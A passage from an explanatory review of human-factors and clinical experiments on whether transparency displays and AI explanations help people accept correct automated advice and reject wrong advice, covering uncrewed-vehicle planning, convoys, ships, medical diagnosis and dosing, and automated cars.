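The low-transparency display shows the recommendation and how heavily the agent weighted each criterion, so a participant can catch this mistake only by doing the calculation. The high-transparency display adds a bar chart of the agent's final figures for each criterion, with a symbol above a bar for each hazard the agent took into account. A participant who sees a storm on Vehicle 1's path but no storm symbol above its bar knows the agent missed it.

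When participants spotted an error, they still had to work out whether it made the advice wrong, because the agent also made harmless errors in a tenth of the missions where its advice was right.

### Accepting more good advice

The 131 participants, all undergraduates, completed 100 missions with each display. The agent was right 75% of the time, and after every mission participants learned whether the agent and they themselves had been right. For the 64 participants who saw no information about the agent's confidence, the averages were:

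| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | d′ | c | Time per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 | 11.9 seconds |
| High transparency | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 | 10.7 seconds |

Over 100 missions, the more transparent display led participants to accept four or five more of the 75 right recommendations. They still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones. Participants also reported a slightly lower workload and more trust in the agent.

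These rates imply a modest overall gain, with participants choosing the better vehicle in about 82% of missions with the first display and just over 86% with the second. The same group scored 84% in practice missions without the agent. This comparison is rough because there were only 20 practice missions and participants were still learning the task, but it suggests that the bare recommendation helped them little.

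Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that transparency strengthened the bias towards agreeing. But if both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best c (lower values mean a stronger bias towards agreeing) is about −0.61 with the low-transparency display and −0.50 with the high-transparency display, so transparency corrected some excessive reluctance to agree. If accepting a wrong plan does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the best c with the high-transparency display is about +0.55, so transparency moved people in the wrong direction.

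The chart may explain why the benefit was so uneven. It spares participants the arithmetic, which saves time and prevents slips when the agent is right. But if the agent has overlooked a hazard, the only clue is a missing symbol, which participants can find only by comparing the chart with the map, one hazard at a time. Errors were easier to see in the maze experiments, where a wrong route visibly ran through a wall.

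Two earlier experiments by the same research group, one with additional tasks and one with time pressure, produced similar results. Transparency made people better at telling right advice from wrong, mostly because they accepted more of the right advice, and it also made them more inclined to agree with the agent. But according to Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency increased automation bias in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which also involved managing several uncrewed vehicles. Participants rejected less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right from wrong. So showing operators a chart of the agent's working doesn't reliably expose its errors, even in a task based on comparing figures.

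### Confidence labels

The other 67 participants also saw a label on each recommendation that marked the agent as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that the labels meant 90% and 60% confidence, which matched the agent's accuracy. In each block of 100 missions, the agent was right in 45 of the 50 cases with the higher label and 30 of the 50 with the lower one.

Participants with labels did no better overall and were no faster than participants without them, but they did take the labels into account. They accepted 91% of right advice and rejected 64% of wrong advice when the label was higher, compared with 87% and 74% when it was lower. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell right advice from wrong, was about the same with both labels, so the labels only changed how inclined they were to agree.

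The two shifts cancelled each other out. Participants accepted about two of the five wrong recommendations with the higher label and about five of the 20 with the lower one, or about seven of 25 in total, the same as in the group without labels.

Labels this accurate could have helped more. A participant who accepted every recommendation with the higher label would have been right in 90% of those missions, whereas the actual average was about 88%. But that participant would also have accepted all five of the agent's confident errors, which may be the errors an operator most needs to catch.

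The researchers had expected the chart to help more when the label showed low confidence, because people would study the agent's working more closely. Participants did take longer over advice with the lower label and reported more workload, but the chart was no more useful to them in those missions than in others.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots had to deal with ice during flight. Pilots who saw up-to-date information about the system's confidence were less prone to automation bias than pilots told only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do better by doing the opposite, and some reported doing so. That strategy doesn't help when advice is right 60% of the time, so operators still have to work out which recommendations are wrong.

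### Does transparency work better with a reliable agent?

People have less reason to check an agent's next recommendation when its past advice has been good. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether transparency could offset this and whether it could stop people from rejecting good advice from an agent that often errs. They assigned 193 people to an agent that was reliable in either 65% or 90% of 120 missions. The low- and high-transparency displays both charted the agent's final figures, but only the high-transparency display showed the hazards and adjustments behind them. This design isolates the effect of showing the agent's working better than a comparison in which only one display includes the calculated results.

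With the less detailed display, people used correct advice less accurately when the agent was unreliable. With the detailed display, reliability made no clear difference. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the underreliance that low reliability causes. However, their scoring was unusually strict, because a hit required participants both to accept the right plan and to report correctly whether the agent's information was accurate. Some misses may have come from people who took the right advice but didn't notice a harmless error in it, which isn't underreliance. The detailed display would also help people notice such errors.

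The more detailed display did not help people catch the reliable agent's mistakes. With it, they rejected 76% of wrong advice from the 65%-reliable agent and 65% of wrong advice from the 90%-reliable agent. With the less detailed display, they rejected 67% of the 90%-reliable agent's wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked less carefully at the reasoning of an agent that was usually right, but they had no eye-tracking data to confirm this.

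The drop from 76% to 65% is also uncertain. It came from a planned comparison between two groups, but across the whole experiment, neither reliability nor its interaction with transparency had a statistically significant effect on the rejection of wrong advice. Participants with the reliable agent also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations each. It is safer to conclude that the detailed display did not make people better at catching a reliable agent's errors, and that it is uncertain whether the display made them worse.

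An experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated drone swarm had a more encouraging result. According to Gegoff and colleagues, transparency helped people use the swarm's advice more accurately, and the researchers found no sign that this benefit depended on whether the swarm was right 70% or 90% of the time. Higher reliability did make people more likely to accept advice without verifying it. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) reports that trust based on transparency was associated with more correct rejections of the swarm's recommendations, while trust based on reliability was associated with fewer rejections overall.

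So the main evidence that transparency stops working once an agent is reliable is one weak comparison, and the swarm experiment doesn't support the idea. Both experiments suggest that reliability makes people check less. Reliability can also affect how people see an agent more than transparency does. In Gegoff's experiment, trust averaged 3.14 out of 5 for the reliable agent and 2.30 for the less reliable agent, and transparency had no effect on it. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* describes research on a similar question, in which people saw a robot make a mistake and some had insight into its reasoning.

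*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested whether prompting people to check more carefully would improve their use of advice in the vehicle task. When their trust was inappropriate, participants received a message to take their time and examine the display carefully. Transparency again made people's use of advice more accurate, but the messages did not, alone or combined with transparency. A general warning gives people a reason to look but doesn't tell them where, and in this task the error might be one missing symbol among several bars.

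### A reason the operator can compare with the news

The clearest case of an explanation helping operators reject bad advice comes from the US Army. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city. An agent suggested a detour whenever the convoy approached a possible danger. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats, answered questions and read messages from their commander, some of which were meant for other units. Over three missions the agent made 18 suggestions, six of them wrong.

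Twenty people saw only the suggested detour, 20 also saw the reason for it, and 20 saw the reason and the age of the information behind it. In a second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map showed possible dangers on the detour as well as on the current route, and the agent's reasons covered both routes.

| Dangers on the map | Agent's message | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions rejected |
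|---|---|---|---|
| Current route only | No reason | 93% | 46% |
| Current route only | Reason | 91% | 81% |
| Current route only | Reason and its age | 94% | 56% |
| Both routes | No reason | 69% | 83% |
| Both routes | Reason | 68% | 85% |
| Both routes | Reason and its age | 74% | 75% |

In the first experiment, a short reason cut the average number of wrong suggestions people accepted from 3.25 to 1.14 out of six, while they accepted right suggestions about as often as before. Appropriate reliance requires this pattern, which the vehicle-selection experiments didn't produce. The reason most likely helped because operators could compare it with what they already knew. Messages from the commander sometimes reported that a danger had passed. If the agent cites fog as the reason for a detour, an operator who has just read that the fog has lifted can tell, without redoing the agent's calculations,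 that the detour is unnecessary.

Adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit, with wrong acceptances rising to 2.65. Wright and colleagues conclude that the added detail was ambiguous and encouraged complacency. But they measured complacency mainly by counting wrong acceptances, so that label doesn't explain why people agreed with the agent. Decision times might have shown whether people were thinking less, but overall times hardly differed between the groups. People may have studied the message but misjudged whether a four-hour-old report was out of date.

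Designers who relied on trust ratings would have chosen the wrong display. People who saw only the agent's reason made the best decisions but rated the agent lowest on average for trust and usability. Those who also saw how old that information was trusted the agent significantly more and made more mistakes.

In the second experiment, which used a fuller map, the agent's reasons had no significant effect. Without them, participants already rejected 83% of wrong suggestions, but they also rejected almost a third of the right ones. Calculated from the group averages, d′ (a measure of how well people told right suggestions from wrong ones) was about 1.4 without reasons on the first experiment's simple map and 1.5 on the fuller one, so the fuller map seems mainly to have made people readier to overrule the agent. Adding reasons in the first experiment had raised d′ to about 2.2. The comparison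 between experiments is only suggestive, because they used different participants and the fuller map sometimes contained conflicting information that made the decision harder.

### Ships

Most of these participants were students or other newcomers to the task. *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues) reports an experiment with 34 ship navigators, who interpreted the output of a system that steers a vessel to avoid collisions and shallow water. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, at four levels of transparency. The levels differed in what the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

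Navigators understood the situation better with more transparent displays, and their mental workload didn't increase. Complex traffic generally made the system harder to follow, but transparency offset this for questions about the system's reasoning. However, navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning, and van de Merwe and colleagues advise caution where decisions are urgent.

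The students in the vehicle task became faster with more transparency, perhaps because the display's charts replaced calculations they would otherwise have done themselves. A navigator, by contrast, doesn't need the system's reasoning to know which way the ship will turn, and reading it takes extra time. The navigator experiment tested understanding, so it can't show whether navigators would have overruled the system when it was wrong.

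Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, measured the decisions of 128 people recruited online. Participants steered a ship among six others and tried to identify which one was hunting or shadowing them. In earlier research, people had managed this unaided only about half the time. An automated aid highlighted the most likely suspect, and half the participants also saw an explanation for the choice. The aid made people faster and more accurate, but the explanation had little effect on any measure.

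People may have ignored the text because the task already took all their attention, which Patton and colleagues mention as a general risk. The text would also have been hard to check, because the aid drew its conclusions from how each ship had moved in response to the participant's own moves, and participants had to remember those movements. Unlike the convoy operators, they had no message from a commander to compare with the aid's reason.

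### From the laboratory to the operations room

Students are a reasonable substitute for operators in some of these tasks. Choosing between two vehicles is mostly arithmetic with figures on the screen and requires no knowledge of the sea or enemy tactics. Experience should matter more when the operator has information that the agent lacks, as in the convoy. An experienced officer might get more from a stated reason than a student does, or might overrule the agent too often. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that studies of experts in more realistic simulations have generally favoured transparency, but the experts in those studies were often monitoring an automated system rather than accepting or rejecting a stream of proposals.

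That difference in role may matter more than expertise. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2021) reports the nuclear control-room results mentioned earlier, in which the benefit of transparency disappeared when the information moved to separate displays and the automation carried out whole procedures instead of controlling individual components. Either change could explain the loss, but the result is still a reason to doubt that findings from an agent that recommends which vehicle to send will apply to one that sends the vehicle itself.

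The error rates are the biggest obstacle to applying these results in practice. The agents in the main experiments were wrong in a quarter to three-eighths of cases, and even Gegoff's reliable agent failed in a tenth. Participants expected errors, met them every few minutes and, in the vehicle task, learned the right answer after each mission. An operator whose agent fails once in a thousand missions has far less reason to compare the chart with the map, and may never find out whether the other vehicle would have been better. Such operators could well still accept good advice faster, since that doesn't depend on meeting errors. The convoy operators' success in rejecting bad advice is less certain to carry over, because they met two wrong suggestions in every half-hour mission. Testing this directly would be slow, because researchers would have to run about 250,000 missions to observe 250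 wrong recommendations from an agent this reliable.

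## Do explanations help clinicians reject a wrong recommendation?

The convoy operators caught more of the agent's errors when they could compare its reasons with their own information. Clinicians should be well placed to do the same, because they can examine the patient, read the chart and look at the X-ray, and they are trained to recognize a reasonable answer. Regulators have called for medical AI to provide explanations partly because they hope this will help clinicians notice its mistakes.

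### Heatmaps and a biased model

A study in 13 US states from April 2022 to January 2023 directly tested whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong recommendations. The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who look after hospital patients. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, was the cause. Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model, one that errs in a consistent way. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap on the X-ray marking the areas that had most influenced the model.

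Participants were 73.0% accurate without AI. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heatmaps. The biased model therefore lowered accuracy by much more than the standard model raised it, and the heatmaps barely changed that. Based on these averages, the AI would make clinicians less accurate overall if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased, or about a third with heatmaps.

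The researchers concluded that the heatmaps did not protect clinicians from the biased model. The heatmaps' effect of 2.3 points was not statistically significant, and its 95% interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. They could therefore have done slight harm or undone more than half of the damage caused by the biased model, but the experiment is fairly strong evidence that they did not undo all of it.

Heatmaps are hard to use partly because they show which area of an image influenced a model's output but not which feature in that area mattered. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describe a heatmap that marks the lower left of a skin lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the AI used it, but the AI may have responded to something else in the same area, such as a ruler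 or a surgeon's pen mark. If the area contains nothing suspicious, the dermatologist cannot tell what the AI used.

The same problem arises with a chest X-ray. A model that predicts pneumonia too often in old people might be detecting age from their bones. The heatmap would then mark ribs, which overlap the lungs in the image, and a busy doctor would have to work out that the model was responding to age.

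### Doses for patients with sepsis

Researchers at Imperial College London have studied dosing decisions in sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make blood pressure collapse. Doctors treat the collapse with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill, and nobody knows the best doses for a given patient. The group's AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system trained on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, recommends doses of both.

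In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for 16 patients each, on a computer. For some patients, the doctors had no help. For others, they saw what colleagues had prescribed, the doses an AI recommended, or the AI's doses with a list of the inputs that had mattered most.

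The AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml with one, compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients unaided. Vasopressor doses also shifted by the same amount with and without the explanation. Some of the shift in fluid doses reflects ordinary disagreement between doctors, since colleagues' doses produced a shift of 70 ml, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. But the AI did influence prescriptions, and explaining its doses had no detectable further effect.

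Nagendran's team suggest several reasons. The recommendation alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion. Or doctors making one demanding decision after another may have decided early on whether to read the explanations at all. Some doctors commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense. This is a problem for designers, because one reason to use such a system is that it may find patterns doctors have missed. A doctor who judges explanations by whether they sound familiar could reject correct new findings as well as errors.

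This experiment had no correct doses, so it couldn't measure appropriate reliance. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, solved this by inventing plainly dangerous recommendations, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. They also moved the experiment to a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors saw six patients, four with safe recommendations and two with unsafe ones. The doctors chose doses, saw the AI's doses, chose again, and said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

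The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If leaving a safe recommendation alone counts as a hit, d′ is about 1.5 and c about +0.2, so the doctors told the two apart well and leaned slightly towards stopping. They may have had good reason to stop some of the safe ones. Among the doctors with eye-tracking data, fluid doses chosen before any advice differed from the group's average by 217 ml an hour, so a dose that one specialist considers safe may look wrong to another.

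Festor and colleagues also report a figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations, which adds cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. They argue that a senior colleague would most likely have caught the error. However, this figure isn't comparable with the 29% for safe recommendations, which excludes such requests. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, in 36% after safe advice and in 57% after unsafe advice, so some of the requests counted in the 92% would probably have happened anyway.

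Doctors can also stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Their own vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two, but unsafe doses were much further from what doctors had planned, so moving a similar share of the way meant a bigger change. The doctors most influenced by unsafe doses tended to ask for help, which is somewhat reassuring where help is available. Junior doctors asked for it in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%.

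The screen always showed four explanations together: how much better the AI rated its choice than the alternatives, the predicted change in the patient's risk of death, the five most important inputs, and the three most influential training cases. No doctor saw the recommendation without them, so we can't tell from the 83% whether the explanations helped.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides indirect evidence from the 19 doctors whose eye movements the equipment could record. They looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. The doctors did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more after unsafe advice, which they might have done if they were investigating what had gone wrong.

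This result is easy to overstate. The average number of glances at an explanation did rise, from 75 to 94, and the researchers calculated that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference reliably. Counting glances is also a poor way to measure whether doctors used an explanation, since one glance could be enough to learn what is wrong. Most likely, the doctors didn't need the explanations, because an experienced doctor can see that a dose is far too high. Doctors can miss less obvious errors. Nagendran's 2023 paper cites a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

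In the simulated ward, the nurse also made up to three scripted attempts to change each doctor's mind in one unsafe case. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dangerous dose to allowing it. Two is too few to estimate a rate, but in a hospital, a colleague who believes the AI's recommendation may well be the person explaining it.

### Explanations in a clinician's own terms

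If heatmaps fail because they don't show which features the model detected, an explanation that names those features should work better. Chanda's team built a system that gives such explanations when distinguishing melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Dermatologists had labelled its training images with the features they look for, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge. The system diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two of these features, then names and outlines them. Because the diagnosis depends on those features, a dermatologist can check whether they are present.

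The researchers tested it on 116 clinicians, who diagnosed images first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles counted equally, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. But explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI by 18%.

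The explanations also made clinicians slightly more likely to agree with the AI. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. That increase could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the explanations helped clinicians catch errors, which in this task can leave a cancer in place. The system also marked diagnoses that had low confidence, but clinicians trusted them just as much as the others.

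*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a later experiment by the same group, had a better result. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with an improved version of the system. They were 79.9% accurate when they saw only its diagnoses and 82.7% accurate when they also saw explanations, a statistically significant gain. This is about half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist, and 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

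The table compares these results with those of the respiratory-failure experiment and a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. The neurosurgeons' figures come from *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that rated only eight of its studies (about one in six), including the neurosurgeon study, as having a low risk of bias.

| Task | No AI | AI advice | Explained AI advice |
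|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure, standard model | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased model | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Melanoma, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 76 dermatologists | not measured | 79.9% | 82.7% |

Participants did slightly better with explanations in every row, which fits the small average benefit Haag found across many kinds of task. Four of the five gains could each be due to chance. In the last three rows, participants always saw the explained advice last. The 76 dermatologists had already diagnosed the same 16 images once before they saw the explanations, so a second look could account for some or all of their improvement. An experiment that showed half of them the explanations first would settle this.

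The results for X-rays are also favourable, but for a narrower question. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), more than 200 physicians reviewed chest X-rays with a suggested diagnosis. Some X-rays also had markings showing where the problem was. The markings improved accuracy by 5.7% among emergency and internal medicine physicians, who have less training in reading X-rays, and by 3.4% among radiologists. Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the two gains are close enough that the experiment gives little reason to think non-specialists benefit more.

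Every suggestion in that experiment was correct. Markings that help a physician find a real shadow on the lung are valuable, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a marking points to a harmless one. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges the same limitation.

For AI advice on chest X-rays, Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared local explanations, which concern the patient at hand, with global ones, which describe how the model works in general. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* that clinicians performed better with local explanations. This makes sense, because a general description of the model gives a doctor nothing to compare with a particular X-ray. But Jackson's team also list the experiment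 among three in which explanations tended to make clinicians do worse when the AI was wrong. When the AI was unsure, explanations helped experts but not non-experts, perhaps because recognizing a poor reason takes expertise.

### What clinicians say they find useful

The evidence suggests that staff opinions are a poor guide to whether a system's explanations help, although hospitals choosing a system are likely to ask for them. In the 2023 sepsis experiment, which had 86 doctors, ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained doses. In the simulated ward, 19 doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 on average, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how often they looked at it. This second sample is too small to rule out a weak link.

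A usefulness rating could still be accurate in a way these measures miss. A doctor may find an explanation useful because it gives good grounds for rejecting a dose, and would then follow the AI less. But if high ratings can accompany either more or less adherence, a hospital can't use them to tell which is happening. Jackson's review describes one study in which the experts who found explanations useful performed worse.

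A doctor interviewed in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred one kind of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth". Others wanted plausible explanations that could challenge their view as well as support it. Checking an explanation against one's own view is a reasonable first test, but it favours explanations that agree with the clinician, which don't help when the clinician and the AI are both wrong. Clinicians in Chanda's first experiment trusted the AI more when its reasons matched the ones they had given, though the correlation was tiny.

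The format of an explanation can also change how much doctors trust it without changing their decisions. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a conversational AI. The AI presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text, and gave wrong suggestions more often in some blocks of cases than in others.

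| Format | Trust (out of 5) | Accuracy | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted text | 4.17 | 96.4% | 92 seconds |
| Decision tree | 4.05 | 97.3% | 93 seconds |
| Flowchart | 3.53 | 95.5% | 106 seconds |
| Table | 3.02 | 96.8% | 88 seconds |

Doctors trusted the highlighted text most and the table least, but over 220 diagnoses with each, their accuracy differed by only one case. Eight of the 22 doctors preferred the highlighted text, more than chose any other format, mainly because it was familiar. The flowchart took doctors time and effort to use, with no visible benefit.

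The experiment provides less evidence about whether any of these formats helps doctors reject wrong advice. Accuracy was too high to leave much room for improvement, and it fell only from 97.5% to 95.5% when the AI was less reliable. The doctors could evidently manage most of the cases by themselves. Every condition also included an explanation, so the results don't show how they would have done without one.

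In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed ten studies and found that explanations increased trust in five of them. They also describe work by Naiseh and colleagues with physicians and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs. Some prescribers skipped explanations that seemed long, redundant or irrelevant to the case. Others misread them or looked only for support for what they already thought. In a follow-up with 41 practitioners, explanations made people more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

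### Faulty explanations for insulin doses

An experiment on insulin comes close to the example of the doctor and the dosing system. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to set doses for 40 patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with an AI's recommended dose, and then with both the AI's dose and an explanation. The rounds were at least a week apart. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

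The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from the explanation was not statistically significant, and the four junior clinicians accounted for most of the overall gain. Confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10.

For ten further cases, the researchers kept the AI's doses but scrambled the explanations, attaching each input to the wrong effect. For instance, a doctor might read that high blood sugar had lowered the dose. The scrambled explanations helped less, and in some cases did harm, with junior clinicians the most affected. The clinicians had evidently taken the explanations seriously.

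This finding is useful, but it doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians reject a wrong recommendation. The recommended doses were as good as before, so the risk was that a bad explanation would lead clinicians to reject good advice. The researchers also measured benefit by combining accuracy with confidence. A junior doctor who gave the same dose but felt less sure of it would score as benefiting less, although doubt is the right response to a nonsensical explanation.

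How He's team produced its good explanations is more troubling. The original method, a relative of the Shapley values described earlier, sometimes gave reasons that contradicted medical knowledge. One patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 units to 3 the day before, and blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8. According to the original explanation, this combination had lowered the new recommended dose, when it should have raised it. The researchers added rules that forced explanations to agree with medical knowledge, and the revised explanation showed the combination raising the dose. Specialists then judged 74.3% of the listed reasons fully correct, up from 52.5%.

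But the rules changed only the explanations, not the network that recommends the doses. If the network was sound and the original explanation misdescribed it, the rules corrected the explanation. But if the network really had learned to give less insulin in that situation, the original explanation was accurate, and the rules removed the one clue that could have alerted a doctor. The specialists assessed whether the reasons were medically correct, which can't show which of these happened. A method that always gives medically sensible reasons will also give them when the dose is wrong.

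### How much do the results vary?

Jackson's review covers 45 studies of clinicians using AI, each with at least 30 participants. Thirteen tested whether explanations changed performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. This count has the same weakness as van de Merwe's, but the results are roughly what we would expect if explanations usually help a little and sometimes make performance worse.

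Only two of the 45 studies directly measured how often clinicians agreed with wrong advice. Most reported overall accuracy, which can hide a rise in overreliance.

Clinicians can also go wrong by rejecting correct advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) gave 223 dermatologists AI advice on whether skin lesions were malignant. The study did not vary explanations. The dermatologists switched to the right answer only 10% of the time when they were wrong at first and the advice was right, and switched to the wrong answer 14% of the time when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. Another measure showed slightly more reliance on correct advice, but AI support raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. For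 doctors like these, an explanation that persuades might do more good than one that encourages doubt, if the AI is usually right.

These findings remain largely untested on real wards. Only two of the studies in Jackson's review took place in real clinical settings. The review also mentions deployments in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgment, so patients' outcomes did not change. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* tested an AI system on patients in several German centres, but it examined neither explanations nor the AI's effect on dermatologists' decisions. A Shanghai hospital has been running He's insulin system since December 2022, with an optional "Expand explanation" button beside each dose, but the experiment with eight clinicians used past records. A trial that recorded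 when doctors click the button, and what they prescribe when the recommended dose is wrong, would show whether explanations help when nobody has asked doctors to read them.

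## Do explanations help people inside and around automated vehicles?

A driver whose automated car meets something it can't handle may have only seconds to respond, while a doctor who doubts a recommended dose can take a few minutes to check the chart. Passengers and pedestrians may have no way to control the car.

Partial automation requires the driver to watch the road the whole time, while conditional automation lets the driver look away until the car signals them to take over. In both cases, appropriate reliance means leaving the car in control while it is handling the situation, taking over when it isn't, and watching more closely when a failure is more likely.

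A passenger relies on a driverless car mainly by choosing to ride in it. An explanation during the trip may make the ride more comfortable, but it usually comes too late to affect that choice. A pedestrian relies on a car by stepping in front of it, expecting it to stop, and this reliance is appropriate only if the car does stop.

### Showing drivers how uncertain the car is

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a display that showed a stylised uncertain face whenever the situation was unclear. Drivers who saw it kept a safer distance, measured by time to collision, the number of seconds before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. Helldin and colleagues (2013) tested a row of seven bars that showed how well the automation was coping. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer than drivers without them, yet took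 over faster when they had to.

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues followed up both experiments with 34 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour for 20 minutes while the drivers did a visual search task on a tablet. Fog sometimes cut visibility from about 1,000 metres to about 90. One group had a display with an animated heartbeat, which sped up from 50 to 140 beats a minute as the fog thickened. Near the end, in the thickest fog, the car signalled the driver to take over, seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle.

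| After the takeover request | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 seconds | 2.09 seconds |
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 seconds | 2.77 seconds |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |

The difference in reaction time could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences were statistically significant. Drivers with the display therefore took over more safely and smoothly, though not clearly sooner. They probably had a better idea of what was around them. As the fog thickened, the share of time they spent looking at the road rose by 22 percentage points, while drivers without the display hardly changed where they looked. Drivers with the display also answered more questions about the traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation.

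Both groups could see the fog, but the display may have helped by showing drivers that fog made the car less reliable, which they might not have worked out themselves. It also turned red for half a second whenever the heartbeat sped up, so it may have worked only as an alarm. The experiment can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

Using the display also took effort. Drivers spent 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request, completed fewer search tasks even in clear weather, and disliked having to keep checking it. Daily commuters in such a car might soon stop checking it.

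The experiment also didn't test what happens if the car fails while the display shows low uncertainty. In the vehicle-selection task, people accepted more of the agent's errors when it was confident, and drivers who learn to look away when the heartbeat is slow could similarly miss a failure. Kunze's results are somewhat reassuring because, in clear weather, drivers with the display trusted the car no more than drivers without it. Helldin's drivers may have been at greater risk, since they looked away for longer when they had the display.

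### What the car is doing, and why

A car can also explain its actions in words. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, asked 64 students to drive a simulated car that braked automatically for hazards such as pedestrians. About a second before it braked, a voice told some students what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), some why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some both, while the rest heard nothing.

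Students who heard only what the car was doing drifted over the edge of the road most often, an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. The researchers suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, which was still their job. This result about behaviour is often cited as evidence that cars should give reasons.

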